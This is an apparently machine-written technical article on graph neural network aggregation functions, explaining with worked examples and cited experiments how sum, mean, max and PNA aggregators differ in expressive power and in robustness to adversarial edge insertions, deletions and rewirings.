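# Robustness of graph neural network aggregation functions to adversarial edge edits

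## Neighbourhood aggregation and edits to a graph's edges

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. For example, the nodes might be bank accounts and the edges payments, or the nodes papers and the edges citations. Each node has a vector of numbers that at first describes the node itself, such as the age of an account or the words of an abstract. The network recomputes every node's vector several times, each time mixing in the vectors of the node's neighbours. It uses the final vectors to make predictions, most often a class for each node, such as "fraudulent" or "legitimate".

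The mixing step uses an aggregation function, or aggregator, to combine any number of neighbour vectors into one. The usual choices are sum, mean and maximum. Anyone who can add or delete edges controls part of the aggregator's input. A spammer can add edges by befriending strangers, and a fraudster can add them by sending money to a respectable shop. How easily such a person can change a prediction depends partly on the aggregator, but researchers disagree about how much.

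### One layer, computed by hand

A node's degree is the number of neighbours whose vectors it aggregates. Neighbours have no inherent order, so the aggregator has to give the same result for any ordering. Two neighbours may have identical vectors, and the input includes both. The input is therefore a multiset, an unordered collection that can contain repeated elements.

Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, write one round of updating, a layer, in a form that covers a large family of these networks:

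h_v(new) = σ(W₁·h_v + W₂·aggr{h_u : u a neighbour of v} + b)

Here h_v is the node's current vector. All nodes in a layer share the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vector b, which are learned during training. W₁ determines how much of its own vector a node keeps, and W₂ determines what it takes from its neighbours. The function σ replaces negative entries with zero. The last layer omits σ, and the largest entry of its output indicates the predicted class. In a directed graph, the neighbours of v are the nodes with an edge pointing to v.

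Take a node v with h_v = (1, 1) and four neighbours, whose vectors are (2, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (4, 3). Let W₁ be the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is, let W₂ have the rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), and let b = (0, −3). The mean of the four neighbours is (2, 1). Multiplying by W₂ gives (1, 1), adding h_v gives (2, 2), and adding b gives (2, −1). After σ the new vector is (2, 0). The other two aggregators, with the same parameters, lead elsewhere:

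| Aggregator | Aggregated vector | Before σ | New vector of v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | (2, 0) |
| Sum | (8, 4) | (5, 2) | (5, 2) |
| Max | (4, 3) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |

Max works entry by entry, so the vector (4, 3) need not in general belong to any one neighbour, though here it does.

### What an edit does to the multiset

A structural edit inserts, deletes or rewires an edge without changing any attributes. *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) explains that inserting an edge at a node adds one vector to the aggregator's input, and deleting an edge removes one. If the edge is undirected, this happens at both of its ends.

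Suppose the layer described above is the last one and uses mean aggregation. Its output for v is (2, −1), so the model predicts the first class. Inserting an edge from a node with the vector (2, 11) adds a fifth element to the multiset, which changes the mean to (2, 3) and the output to (0, 1). The model now predicts the second class, although v's own vector has not changed.

Rewiring combines the two operations. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026) defines it as replacing the target of a directed edge while keeping its source. The old target's multiset loses an element and the new target's gains one. The paper's networks also pass vectors backwards along each edge, from target to source. In that direction, the source's multiset stays the same size, but one element is replaced by another.

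The aggregator of the graph convolutional network (GCN), the model attacked in much of the robustness literature, multiplies each neighbour's vector by 1/√(|N_u|·|N_v|), where |N_u| and |N_v| are the sizes of the two nodes' neighbourhoods, with each node included in its own neighbourhood. A new edge at u therefore adds an element to u's multiset and also reduces the weight of u's vector at each of u's other neighbours.

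Later layers spread the change to other nodes. Suppose a three-layer network gets a new edge pointing to node w. The first layer computes a different vector for w. In the second layer, the nodes that aggregate w have as many elements as before, but one of them has a new value. The third layer spreads the change one step further. In general, with K layers and the update formula above, an edit at w can affect nodes up to K − 1 steps away. In a GCN the limit is K steps, because the weights already change in the first layer. The change may not reach all these nodes, for instance because σ sets it to zero.

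An adversary can use this to influence a node without modifying it directly. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018), the first study of adversarial attacks on graphs with node attributes, distinguishes the target, whose prediction the adversary wants to change, from the attacker nodes, which the adversary controls. Every edited edge must have at least one attacker node as an endpoint. The attack is direct if the target is the only attacker node, and it is an influencer attack if the target is not an attacker node. For example, a fraudster might hijack some accounts to change the prediction for an account they do not control.

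### What the adversary may do

A robustness claim means little without a definition of the allowed edits. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) divides the possible edges into fixed ones, which cannot change, and fragile ones, which the adversary can add or remove. This division can limit the adversary to deletions, by making exactly the existing edges fragile, or to insertions, by fixing all existing edges and making absent edges fragile.

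With no further limit, a set F of fragile edges allows 2^|F| different graphs. Budgets cut this down. A global budget Δ caps the number of edits in the whole graph, and a local budget caps the number at each node. Liu and colleagues combine these into a set Q(G) of allowed graphs. Writing E for the original edges and Ẽ for the edited ones, a graph belongs to Q(G) if

- it differs from G only on fragile edges,
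- |E∖Ẽ| + |Ẽ∖E| ≤ Δ, that is, deletions plus insertions stay within the global budget, and
- at each node v, the number of incoming neighbours lost plus the number gained is at most δ_v.

The last condition limits how many elements may enter or leave v's multiset. Their full definition also lets attributes vary within given ranges. Papers do not always define budgets the same way. Bojchevski and Günnemann apply the local limit to a node's outgoing edges. Heijmans and colleagues count a rewired edge as one unit of Δ, whereas the formula above would count two, a deletion and an insertion.

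Even a small budget allows a great many edited graphs. The citation network Cora, a standard test case, has 2,485 nodes in the version that Chen and colleagues use, which gives about 3.1 million pairs of nodes. If every pair is fragile and the budget Δ is 2, there are nearly 4.8 trillion ways to choose two pairs to edit.

A budget is also only a rough approximation of what a real adversary could get away with. Zügner and colleagues also require the edited graph to pass a statistical test on its degree distribution, since visibly odd degrees would reveal the attack. In his chapter on robustness in the textbook *Graph Neural Networks*, Günnemann points out that changing an attribute may be easy where injecting an edge is hard.

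In an evasion attack, the adversary edits the graph after training, so the network's parameters stay the same. In a poisoning attack, the adversary edits the graph before training, so the parameters themselves change. Poisoning is harder for the adversary because finding the most damaging edits requires working out what the network would learn from each candidate graph. Zügner and colleagues argue that poisoning is nonetheless the natural setting for much work on graphs. Often the network trains on one large graph that has a few labelled nodes and already contains the nodes to classify, so editing those nodes' edges also changes the training data.

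Finally, attacks differ in what the adversary knows. In the white-box setting, the adversary knows everything about the network, including its parameters. In black-box settings the adversary knows much less, though definitions vary. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (2018) distinguishes a practical version, in which the adversary sees only the network's predictions, from a restricted one, in which the adversary may query some samples and must then attack others. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) adds an intermediate grey-box setting, in which the adversary has the training data and labels but not the network, and trains a substitute network to plan the attack.

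Few real fraudsters have white-box knowledge. Strong claims of robustness should still be tested in the white-box setting, as Günnemann notes, because a network that withstands an adversary who knows everything also withstands one who knows less. An attacker's lack of knowledge also gives only limited protection, since edits that fool one network often fool another.

### When a prediction is robust

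A prediction for a node t is robust if the network assigns t the same class on every graph in Q(G).

An equivalent definition uses the margin, which is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. The prediction is robust if the margin stays positive on every graph in Q(G), so robustness depends on F and Δ as well as on the node and the network. In the example above, the margin of v is 2 − (−1) = 3. Deleting one of the two (2, 0) neighbours lowers it to about 2.3, and deleting either of the other two raises it to about 3.7. The prediction is therefore robust if the adversary may delete one edge of v. If the adversary may instead insert the edge from (2, 11), the margin falls to −1 and the prediction is not robust.

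If an attacker can edit only one edge, and that edge must touch the target node, every possible edit can be tested. Chen and colleagues did this for a two-layer GCN, using each node in two citation networks, Cora and Citeseer, as the target in turn. They trained the GCN once and kept its parameters fixed.

| Share of nodes whose class one edit can change | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 79.57% | 14.26% |
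| Citeseer | 84.66% | 13.77% |

Allowing both insertions and deletions gave the same totals as allowing insertions alone, so any node that a deletion could flip could also be flipped by an insertion. The search was exhaustive, so these figures are exact for direct edits. They don't cover edits further away, and allowing those could lower the share of robust nodes but not raise it.

With larger edit budgets, there are too many possible edits to check them all, so researchers use attack algorithms to search for a harmful one. A successful attack proves that a prediction is not robust, but robustness can't be inferred from a failed attack, since a better one might have succeeded.

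A robust network can still be wrong, because it can predict the same incorrect class under every allowed edit. Günnemann gives the extreme case of a model that always predicts the same class, which is perfectly robust but useless. Robustness figures should therefore be reported with accuracy figures.

### Why the aggregator is only one source of fragility

Chen and colleagues conclude from their count that GCNs are vulnerable to structural edits because their aggregator is not robust. An edit does enter the computation through the aggregator, but the other parts of the update formula determine what happens to the disturbance afterwards.

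The weights are the simplest case. If we halve every entry of W₂ in the example of node v and keep the mean, the output is (1.5, −1.5) before the edit and (0.5, −0.5) after we insert a neighbour with features (2, 11), so the network still predicts the first class. The aggregated vector moves from (2, 1) to (2, 3), as before, but the network now gives it less weight. If W₂ is zero, no edge edit can change the output, but the network also ignores the graph.

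Günnemann describes an earlier experiment he ran with Daniel Zügner that supports the same point with trained networks. A poisoning attack altered 5% of the edges and reduced accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points. Weights trained on the poisoned graph also performed poorly on the clean graph, but weights trained on the clean graph were almost as accurate on the poisoned one. The attack therefore did its damage mostly through the weights the network learned. Because the attack targeted overall accuracy, the experiment does not show that clean weights would protect a single node against edits aimed at it.

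The number of layers determines how far from a node an edit can be and still affect it. Robustness also depends on the data. Ngo and colleagues ran seven attacks on four networks without defences and found that high-degree nodes resisted well, with misclassification rates between 0.05 and 0.28 under poisoning. They also compared homophilous graphs, where neighbours tend to share a class, with heterophilous graphs, where they tend not to. With a budget of one edit, the average misclassification rate was 27.78% on the homophilous graphs and 33.96% on the heterophilous ones. With five edits, the rate was higher on the homophilous graphs, at 52.21% compared with 46.86%. Settings such as the number of layers and the learning rate also affected the results. On Cora and Citeseer, networks tuned for accuracy were generally easier to attack than networks with fixed settings, while on a third citation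 graph, PubMed, tuning sometimes improved robustness.

Training can also target robustness directly. In adversarial training, the network learns from graphs that an attack has already edited. Heijmans and colleagues report that this consistently improved the robustness of their payment-network models without changing the aggregators. Their result covers only attacks they devised themselves, and Günnemann, surveying earlier work on edge edits, found the gains from adversarial training inconsistent. Still, the result from Heijmans and colleagues suggests that robustness does not depend on the aggregator alone.

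The need to retrain complicates comparisons between aggregators. Replacing the mean with the maximum in a trained network normally requires retraining, because the old weights no longer suit the new inputs. The retrained network then differs from the original in its weights as well as its aggregator.

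## What sum, mean and max can tell apart

If an aggregator gives two neighbourhoods the same vector, nothing later in the layer can separate them, whatever the weights. In the example of node v, the mean of the four neighbours was (2, 1), and a single neighbour with the vector (2, 1) would have given the same mean. A single neighbour with (4, 3) would have given the same maximum, and two neighbours with (4, 2) each would have given the same sum, (8, 4).

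Sum, mean and max all lose information when applied to raw neighbour vectors. They differ in how much of it a network can preserve by transforming each vector before aggregating.

### Injective sums

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. An aggregator that is injective on multisets gives two neighbourhoods the same vector only if they contain the same elements, each the same number of times.

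Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018) proved in *How Powerful Are Graph Neural Networks?* that, under two conditions, there is a function f for which the sum of f(x) over the neighbours is different for every multiset of neighbour vectors. The possible vectors must be countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, and neighbourhoods must have a maximum size.

Their proof defines f so that each kind of neighbour has its own digit in the sum. Let Z(x) be the position of x in the list, and let N be larger than the size of any neighbourhood. Then f(x) = N^(−Z(x)). With N = 10, a neighbour of kind 1 contributes 0.1, one of kind 2 contributes 0.01, and one of kind 3 contributes 0.001. Two neighbours of kind 1 and one of kind 3 sum to 0.201, and the digits give the number of neighbours of each kind. No digit can overflow, because every neighbourhood has fewer than ten elements.

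Without a suitable f, the sum is not injective. For example, the multisets {1, 1, 1, 1, 1} and {2, 3} both sum to 5. The sums stay equal even if a matrix W and then σ are applied to each element x. All the elements are positive, so each entry of Wx has the same sign for all of them, and σ either sets that entry to zero for every element or leaves it proportional to x. Adding a bias can make the sums differ, since σ(x − 1) sums to 0 over the five ones and to 3 over {2, 3}.

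To get a flexible enough f, Xu and colleagues designed the graph isomorphism network (GIN), whose layers contain a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that can approximate any continuous function:

h_v(new) = MLP((1 + ε)·h_v + sum of h_u over the neighbours u of v)

The MLP in one layer outputs the vectors that the next layer sums. The number ε, fixed or learned, weights a node's own vector differently from its neighbours' vectors, so that the network can distinguish the node from its neighbours.

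No choice of f makes the mean or the maximum injective. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with three pairs of neighbourhoods. As a numerical example, suppose each neighbour is an account, with the vector (1, 0) if it is clean (C) and (0, 1) if it is flagged (F).

| Neighbourhoods | Sum | Mean | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| {C, C} and {C, C, C} | (2, 0) and (3, 0) | (1, 0) for both | (1, 0) for both |
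| {C, F} and {C, F, F} | (1, 1) and (1, 2) | (1/2, 1/2) and (1/3, 2/3) | (1, 1) for both |
| {C, F} and {C, C, F, F} | (1, 1) and (2, 2) | (1/2, 1/2) for both | (1, 1) for both |

The mean separates {C, F} from {C, F, F} because the flagged share rises from a half to two thirds. It cannot separate {C, F} from {C, C, F, F} because doubling every element leaves the shares unchanged. The maximum cannot tell any of these three multisets apart because each contains both C and F. With a suitable f, the mean separates exactly those multisets whose elements occur in different proportions, and the maximum separates exactly those that contain different elements. If neighbours' vectors rarely repeat, the mean loses little information, and Xu and colleagues consider it as powerful as the sum in that case.

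Injectivity guarantees only that different inputs give different outputs, and the difference may be tiny. In the digit code with N = 10, one more neighbour of kind 9 changes the sum by a billionth. Xu and colleagues left open how close a trained network's outputs are to each other and how the result extends to continuous attributes.

### The ceiling set by colour refinement

Even with an injective aggregator, a network cannot distinguish all graphs. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the nodes of one turns it into the other. The 1968 Weisfeiler-Leman test can often show quickly that two graphs are not isomorphic. Geerts and Reutter (2022), in *Expressiveness and Approximation Properties of Graph Neural Networks*, describe tests of this kind as the standard measure of what graph neural networks can separate.

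Colour refinement is the simplest version of the Weisfeiler-Leman test for whether two graphs are isomorphic. All nodes start with the same colour, or with colours that encode their attributes. In each round, every node gets a new colour based on its old colour and the multiset of its neighbours' colours. Two nodes get the same new colour only if both match. If the two graphs ever have different numbers of nodes of some colour, they are not isomorphic.

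Compare a path of four nodes with a star, in which one centre has an edge to each of three leaves. Both graphs have four nodes and three edges, and all nodes start white. One round gives:

| Neighbours' colours | Nodes in the path | Nodes in the star |
|---|---|---|
| {white} | 2 | 3 |
| {white, white} | 2 | 0 |
| {white, white, white} | 0 | 1 |

The counts differ, so the test separates the graphs after one round. When all nodes start with the same colour, the first round sorts them by degree. *Pebble Games and Linear Equations* (2012) explains that the second round also considers how many neighbours of each degree a node has.

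A graph neural network does much the same with vectors in place of colours. If two nodes have the same colour after a round, their own colours and their neighbours' colours matched before it, so the corresponding layer has identical inputs at both nodes and computes identical vectors. Xu and colleagues used this argument to prove that no network that works by neighbourhood aggregation can separate two graphs that colour refinement cannot. They also proved that a network with enough layers can separate every pair of graphs that colour refinement separates if it uses injective functions to aggregate, to update, and to combine all node vectors into one vector for the graph. GIN can satisfy these conditions because it uses sums. A network that uses only means or only maxima cannot even separate the path from the star if all nodes start with the same vector, because every node then has the same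 vector after every layer.

The Weisfeiler-Lehman test cannot distinguish some simple graphs. *word2vec, node2vec, graph2vec, X2vec* (2020) gives the example of a cycle of six nodes and a pair of separate triangles. Every node in both graphs has two neighbours, so all nodes keep the same colour in every round of the test. Networks limited by the test therefore cannot count the connected components of a graph without node attributes, as *A Short Tutorial on The Weisfeiler-Lehman Test And Its Variants* (2022) points out. An adversary could turn the cycle into the triangles with two deletions and two insertions without changing any prediction, which suggests that expressive power and robustness may conflict.

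### Aggregators as questions about neighbours

The pairs of neighbourhoods above show what a single aggregation step can separate. *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation* (Schönherr and Lutz, 2025) describes which properties of a node a whole network can test. It treats the network as a binary classifier of nodes and matches each aggregator with a version of modal logic, a formal language that describes a node through its own labels and those of the nodes around it.

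The match is exact in what they call the non-uniform setting, where one may choose a different network for each graph size:

| Aggregator | Matching logic | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Max | Modal logic | Is some neighbour flagged? |
| Mean | Ratio modal logic | Are at least half of the neighbours flagged? |
| Sum | Graded modal logic | Are at least three neighbours flagged? |

All three logics allow "and", "or" and "not", and questions can contain other questions. For example, a network that uses sum aggregation can test whether a node has at least three neighbours that each have at least two flagged neighbours.

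In this setting, sum is strictly more expressive than mean, and mean is strictly more expressive than max. A mean network can test whether some neighbour is flagged by checking whether the flagged share is above zero. A max network cannot test whether at least half are flagged, because it cannot distinguish a node with one flagged neighbour out of two from a node with one out of three. A sum network can run this test by covering each possible number of neighbours up to the maximum, for example one neighbour with one flagged, or two neighbours with at least one flagged. But a mean network cannot test whether at least two neighbours are flagged, because the flagged share is 100% both for a node whose only neighbour is flagged and for a node with two neighbours, both flagged.

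These results depend on the limit on graph size. In a graph with at most n nodes, two different shares differ by at least 1/n². Schönherr and Lutz's construction for the mean multiplies shares by n² to turn that gap into a clear yes or no, so larger graphs need larger weights.

In the uniform setting, one network has to work for graphs of every size. If one of a node's k neighbours is flagged, the mean is 1/k, which approaches zero as k grows, so no fixed weight can keep it clearly above zero for every k. Schönherr and Lutz show that mean is then less expressive than max, and sum remains the most expressive. This ranking assumes that the update functions are continuous and that the final answer depends on whether one output passes a threshold, both of which are usually true in practice. It also covers only properties that monadic second-order logic, a standard formal language for graphs,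 can express. Under these conditions, a mean network can still test whether some neighbour is flagged, or whether every neighbour is. Unlike a max network, it cannot combine "some" and "every" in one nested test, such as whether some neighbour has only flagged neighbours.

The uniform ranking is easy to misread because monadic second-order logic cannot express comparisons of proportions, which the mean handles well. Even in the uniform setting, a mean network can test whether a node has more flagged neighbours than clean ones. With continuous updates, however, it cannot test whether more than half of a node's neighbours have more than half of their own neighbours flagged. If node degrees have a fixed upper limit, the non-uniform results also hold in the uniform setting.

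### When expressive power improves accuracy

The theory predicts accuracy best when nodes have no informative attributes, so that the network has to rely on the graph's structure. To test this, Xu and colleagues trained versions of GIN with different aggregators to classify whole graphs from nine datasets. In two of the datasets, each graph represents a Reddit discussion, the nodes are users, and all nodes start with the same vector. The mean did no better than guessing on these, with 50.0% accuracy on the dataset with two classes and 20.0% on the one with five, while the sum reached 92.4% and 57.5%. Xu and colleagues could not test the maximum on these two datasets because of memory limits.

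Giving each node its degree as an attribute should close the gap, because multiplying the mean by the degree gives the sum. But the mean's accuracy rose only to 71.2% and 41.3%, so the network did not necessarily learn the right function even though it could represent it. On the other seven datasets, where nodes had informative attributes or their degrees from the start, the mean's accuracy was within six percentage points of the sum's, and on one it was two points higher.

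In *When Design Rules Break*, Sharma and Sharma (2026) make the most direct comparison of sum, mean and max for node classification. They trained two-layer GINs on 24 datasets, changing only the aggregator and repeating each run with ten random seeds. On two datasets, all three versions ended up predicting the most common class. On the other 22, sum was most accurate on 13, max on eight and mean on one. The table gives the accuracies for the eight datasets in which a node's class reveals most about its neighbours' classes.

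| Dataset | Sum | Mean | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 77.4% | 75.8% | 78.0% |
| CiteSeer | 60.9% | 56.7% | 60.0% |
| DBLP | 84.5% | 82.4% | 84.8% |
| Cora | 75.5% | 68.6% | 73.0% |
| Coauthor-Physics | 96.2% | 76.0% | 96.3% |
| Coauthor-CS | 92.5% | 40.6% | 92.0% |
| Amazon-Photo | 89.9% | 33.3% | 89.6% |
| Amazon-Computers | 82.9% | 37.3% | 37.3% |

The mean collapsed on Coauthor-CS, a network of researchers who write papers together, and on the two Amazon networks of products bought together. The mean's loss of counts does not explain most of this well, because the maximum also discards counts and nearly matched the sum on Coauthor-CS and Amazon-Photo.

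A further experiment points to training instead. These GINs had no batch normalisation, a common step that rescales the values inside a network during training. The scale of those values depends heavily on the aggregator. *Aggregation Dispersion* (2026) notes that repeated summing makes the total weight on a node's inputs grow exponentially with the number of layers, while averaging keeps it at one. When Sharma and Sharma added batch normalisation, the sum's lead over the mean fell from 51.9 to 1.9 percentage points on Coauthor-CS, from 45.6 to 6.3 on Amazon-Computers and from 56.6 to 14.4 on Amazon-Photo.

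Sharma and Sharma compared the sum and the mean on five Facebook friendship networks, where the task was to predict users' recorded gender. The sum beat the mean by 5 to 10 points. Batch normalisation widened the gap on the three networks where they report it, so differences in scale do not explain the result. But the result may not be stable. When they varied the number of layers on four of these networks, the mean beat the sum on three of them with two layers, the same number as in the main experiment.

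The ranking also depends on the rest of the architecture. Sharma and Sharma repeated the comparison with GraphSAGE, which uses separate weights for a node's own vector and the aggregated one. The mean beat the sum by 2.4 points on Cora and 7.0 on CiteSeer, although the sum had won on both datasets with GIN.

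## Several aggregators at once, with degree scalers

No single aggregator was the most accurate on every dataset, so a designer might compute several and learn their weights during training. There is also a theoretical reason to combine them. The proof that a sum can be injective assumes that the set of possible neighbour vectors is countable. The real numbers are uncountable, and many attributes, such as an account's balance, are real numbers or close to it, as are the values that a network computes in its inner layers.

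Corso, Cavalleri and colleagues (2020) studied this continuous case in *Principal Neighbourhood Aggregation for Graph Nets* and designed a layer for it, Principal Neighbourhood Aggregation (PNA). They require an aggregator to be continuous, meaning that a small change in the neighbours' values changes the output only slightly. This rules out the digit code described earlier, which can give very different codes to nearly equal values.

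### Why one continuous aggregator is not enough

Suppose each neighbour's attribute is one real number, and each aggregator turns these numbers into a single number. Corso and colleagues proved that telling apart all multisets of n real numbers takes at least n continuous aggregators.

The case n = 2 illustrates the idea. Each multiset of two numbers corresponds to a point in the plane, with the smaller number first, and every point on the circle of radius 1 around (0, 10) represents a different multiset. For any continuous aggregator, consider the difference between its value at a point on the circle and its value at the opposite point. Moving halfway round the circle swaps the two points, which reverses the sign of this difference. Since the difference changes continuously, it must be zero somewhere, and there the aggregator gives two different multisets the same value. For the mean, this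 happens at about {−0.7, 10.7} and {0.7, 9.3}, which both have mean 5.

For larger n, the proof uses the Borsuk–Ulam theorem. It states that if a continuous function assigns n − 1 numbers to each point on the surface of an n-dimensional ball, then some pair of opposite points is assigned the same numbers.

With n aggregators the task is possible. The first could output the smallest number, the second the next smallest, and so on. Another option is to use the mean and the second to n-th moments, which measure the spread and shape of the values around the mean. If neighbourhoods can have any size up to n, one more aggregator is needed to output the size.

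The theorem is about how many numbers the aggregators output and does not require different kinds of aggregator. The sums of x, x², x³, ..., xⁿ also determine a multiset of n numbers. A GIN that transforms each neighbour's number into a long vector before summing therefore has many aggregators in the theorem's sense. Experiments are needed to show whether a mixture of means and maxima works better than many sums.

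The theorem also depends on continuity. Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz (2026), in *Fixed Aggregation Features Can Rival GNNs*, note that a single number can preserve all the inputs if the aggregator may be discontinuous. They use a function that interleaves the digits of its inputs into one number. Its output depends on the order of the inputs, but sorting them first would make it an aggregator. The function can send nearly equal inputs to distant outputs, and classifiers trained on its output performed poorly on several datasets. On the Roman-Empire dataset, it reached 80.3% accuracy, higher than every simpler aggregator they tried but below the 91.1% of a trained GCN.

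### What the four aggregators miss

PNA uses the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum and the minimum. Each misses differences that another detects:

| Neighbourhoods | Mean | Standard deviation | Max | Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 0, 3} and {0, 3, 3} | 1 and 2 | 1.41 for both | 3 for both | 0 for both |
| {0, 4, 4, 8} and {0, 0, 8, 8} | 4 for both | 2.83 and 4 | 8 for both | 0 for both |
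| {0, 3, 3} and {1, 1, 4} | 2 for both | 1.41 for both | 3 and 4 | 0 and 1 |
| {2} and {2, 2} | 2 for both | 0 for both | 2 for both | 2 for both |

Concatenating the four results distinguishes two neighbourhoods if at least one aggregator does. It cannot distinguish {2} from {2, 2}, because none of the four results changes when every element occurs twice as often. PNA therefore also multiplies the results by degree scalers, which are factors that depend on the node's degree. Multiplying by the degree itself would be enough here, since it turns the two means into 2 and 4.

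Some pairs of neighbourhoods remain inseparable. For example, {0, 2, 5, 5, 8} and {0, 3, 3, 6, 8} have the same mean, standard deviation, maximum and minimum, and scalers do not help because both have five elements. Such pairs must exist because, by the theorem, four continuous aggregators cannot separate all multisets of five numbers.

### The PNA layer, computed by hand

A PNA layer first applies a learned transformation to each neighbour's vector, which can also take into account the node's own vector and any attributes of the edge. In the experiments of Corso and colleagues a linear transformation was enough. The layer then computes the four aggregators entry by entry and multiplies each result by three scalers, given by

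S(d, α) = (log(d + 1) / δ)^α, with α = 0, 1 and −1.

Here d is the node's degree, and δ is the average of log(d + 1) over the training set, so the scaler is close to 1 for a node of typical degree. With α = 0, the scaler leaves the aggregated vector unchanged. With α = 1, it amplifies the vectors of high-degree nodes, and with α = −1, it shrinks them.

Take the node v from the earlier example, with neighbours (2, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (4, 3), and suppose the first transformation leaves these vectors as they are. Suppose also that the training set has three nodes, with degrees 1, 1 and 4. Then δ = (0.69 + 0.69 + 1.61)/3 ≈ 1.00. Since v has degree 4, its scalers are 1, 1.61 and 1/1.61 ≈ 0.62, which gives twelve vectors:

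| Aggregator | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (2, 1) | (3.22, 1.61) | (1.24, 0.62) |
| Standard deviation | (1.41, 1.22) | (2.28, 1.97) | (0.88, 0.76) |
| Max | (4, 3) | (6.45, 4.84) | (2.48, 1.86) |
| Min | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The layer joins these twelve vectors and v's own vector into one list of 26 numbers. In general, vectors of length F produce a list of length 13F. A second learned transformation, again linear in the original experiments, reduces the list to F numbers.

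This last step lets the network learn how each aggregator's influence should depend on degree. If the three versions of the mean get the weights a, b and c for some output entry, together they contribute the mean multiplied by a + b·S + c/S, where S is the scaler for α = 1. Training can make this factor grow, shrink or stay constant as the degree increases. An edge edit also changes the degree, so it affects PNA through both the aggregators and the scalers.

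### The sum as a scaled mean

Multiplying the mean by the degree gives the sum. Corso and colleagues proved that the mean can distinguish all multisets when multiplied by any function of the degree that never takes the same value twice, under the same conditions as for the sum and again with a suitable transformation f of each neighbour's vector.

Their f is the digit code plus a constant K. Every f(x), and therefore every mean of them, lies between K and K + 1. Multiplying by log(d + 1) puts the result for a neighbourhood of size d between K·log(d + 1) and (K + 1)·log(d + 1). If K is large enough, the ranges for different sizes do not overlap, so the result determines the size. For neighbourhoods of one to nine elements, K = 21 is enough, because eight neighbours give at most 48.34 and nine give at least 48.35. Once the size is known, one can undo the scaling, recover the sum and read off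 its digits.

The constant matters because scaling an aggregated value of zero always gives zero, so the result doesn't depend on the degree. For example, all three scaled versions of the minimum over v's neighbours are (0, 0).

The theorem allows the degree itself as a scaler, but Corso and colleagues preferred its logarithm, partly because it slows the exponential growth caused by repeated summing. If every node in a graph has 100 neighbours with equal vectors, four layers of summing multiply the values by 100 million, ignoring the weights. With a logarithmic scaler and δ = log 5, the factor is 2.87 per layer, or about 68 after four layers. Earlier research had found that networks with sum aggregation generalise poorly to graphs larger than their training graphs, and Corso and colleagues saw this growth as one cause.

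The other reason is that the logarithm may better represent a node's influence. The paper gives the example of three social-media accounts with 5 million, 1 million and 100 followers. On a linear scale, the account with 1 million is closer to the one with 100 than to the one with 5 million. On a logarithmic scale, it is 1.6 from the account with 5 million and 9.2 from the one with 100.

Some tasks require ignoring the degree. In *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026), the input graphs represent other neural networks, and duplicating neurons in the right way enlarges such a network without changing what it computes. The paper therefore uses a version of PNA whose output stays the same when every neighbour is repeated the same number of times. This version keeps the mean, standard deviation, maximum and minimum but drops the sum and every scaler except α = 0.

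### The original experiments

Corso and colleagues first tested PNA on random graphs of 15 to 50 nodes. The six tasks came from graph theory and included finding the distance from a given node to every other node and deciding whether the graph was connected. They then tested it on two standard sets of molecules, ZINC and MolHIV, and two sets of images converted to graphs, CIFAR10 and MNIST. They compared PNA with a version without scalers and with networks that used only a sum or only a maximum. For the graph-theory tasks, the table gives the base-10 logarithm of the mean squared error, averaged over tasks, so a value lower by 0.3 means about half the error.

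| Test | PNA | PNA without scalers | Sum only | Max only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six graph tasks, one network for all (log error) | −3.13 | −2.77 | −2.53 | −2.50 |
| Six graph tasks, one network for each (log error) | −2.86 | −2.07 | −2.68 | −2.10 |
| ZINC (mean absolute error) | 0.320 | 0.413 | 0.381 | 0.468 |
| ZINC with edge attributes (mean absolute error) | 0.188 | 0.247 | 0.288 | 0.328 |
| CIFAR10 (accuracy) | 70.2% | 70.5% | 65.4% | 69.7% |
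| MNIST (accuracy) | 97.2% | 97.4% | 96.7% | 97.4% |

Much of PNA's advantage came from the scalers. Without them, its four aggregators did worse than the sum alone when each graph task had its own network, and also on ZINC without edge attributes. Unlike the sum, the four unscaled aggregators do not depend on the degree. In the image graphs, every node has eight edges, so scalers add no information, and removing them improved accuracy slightly. On MolHIV, the scalers made little difference.

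The additional aggregators also helped. With one network for all six tasks and no scalers, the mean, maximum and minimum together reached −2.57, and adding the standard deviation improved this to −2.77. Adding higher moments to the mean improved results up to about the third moment, but further moments made them worse, which the paper attributes to harder training and overfitting.

PNA's extra weights do not explain its lead on the graph tasks. It had 8,350 parameters, and enlarging the other networks to between 10,000 and 12,400 made them less accurate. The ablations only compare using scalers with using none, so they do not show whether scaling by the logarithm of the degree works better than scaling by the degree itself.

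Later evidence suggests that PNA's scalers already supply most of the useful information about degree. *Placing Degree Scales After LayerNorm* (2026) tests a degree-dependent factor applied later in the network, after a step that rescales each node's vector to a standard size, and finds that it adds little to a PNA network.

### The same ceiling as before

Adding aggregators and scalers does not let PNA distinguish nodes that colour refinement cannot. Geerts and Reutter proved that t layers of neighbourhood aggregation can separate no more nodes than t rounds of colour refinement, whatever aggregation functions the layers use. The scalers do not help, because nodes that share a colour after a round also have the same degree.

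Without node attributes, PNA therefore cannot always determine whether a graph is connected, yet the original benchmark included this task. It was feasible because Corso and colleagues gave every node a random number between 0 and 1 as an attribute, which in practice identifies the node. A network can then repeatedly replace each node's number with the largest in its neighbourhood and check at the end whether all nodes have the same number.

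### Learning the aggregator

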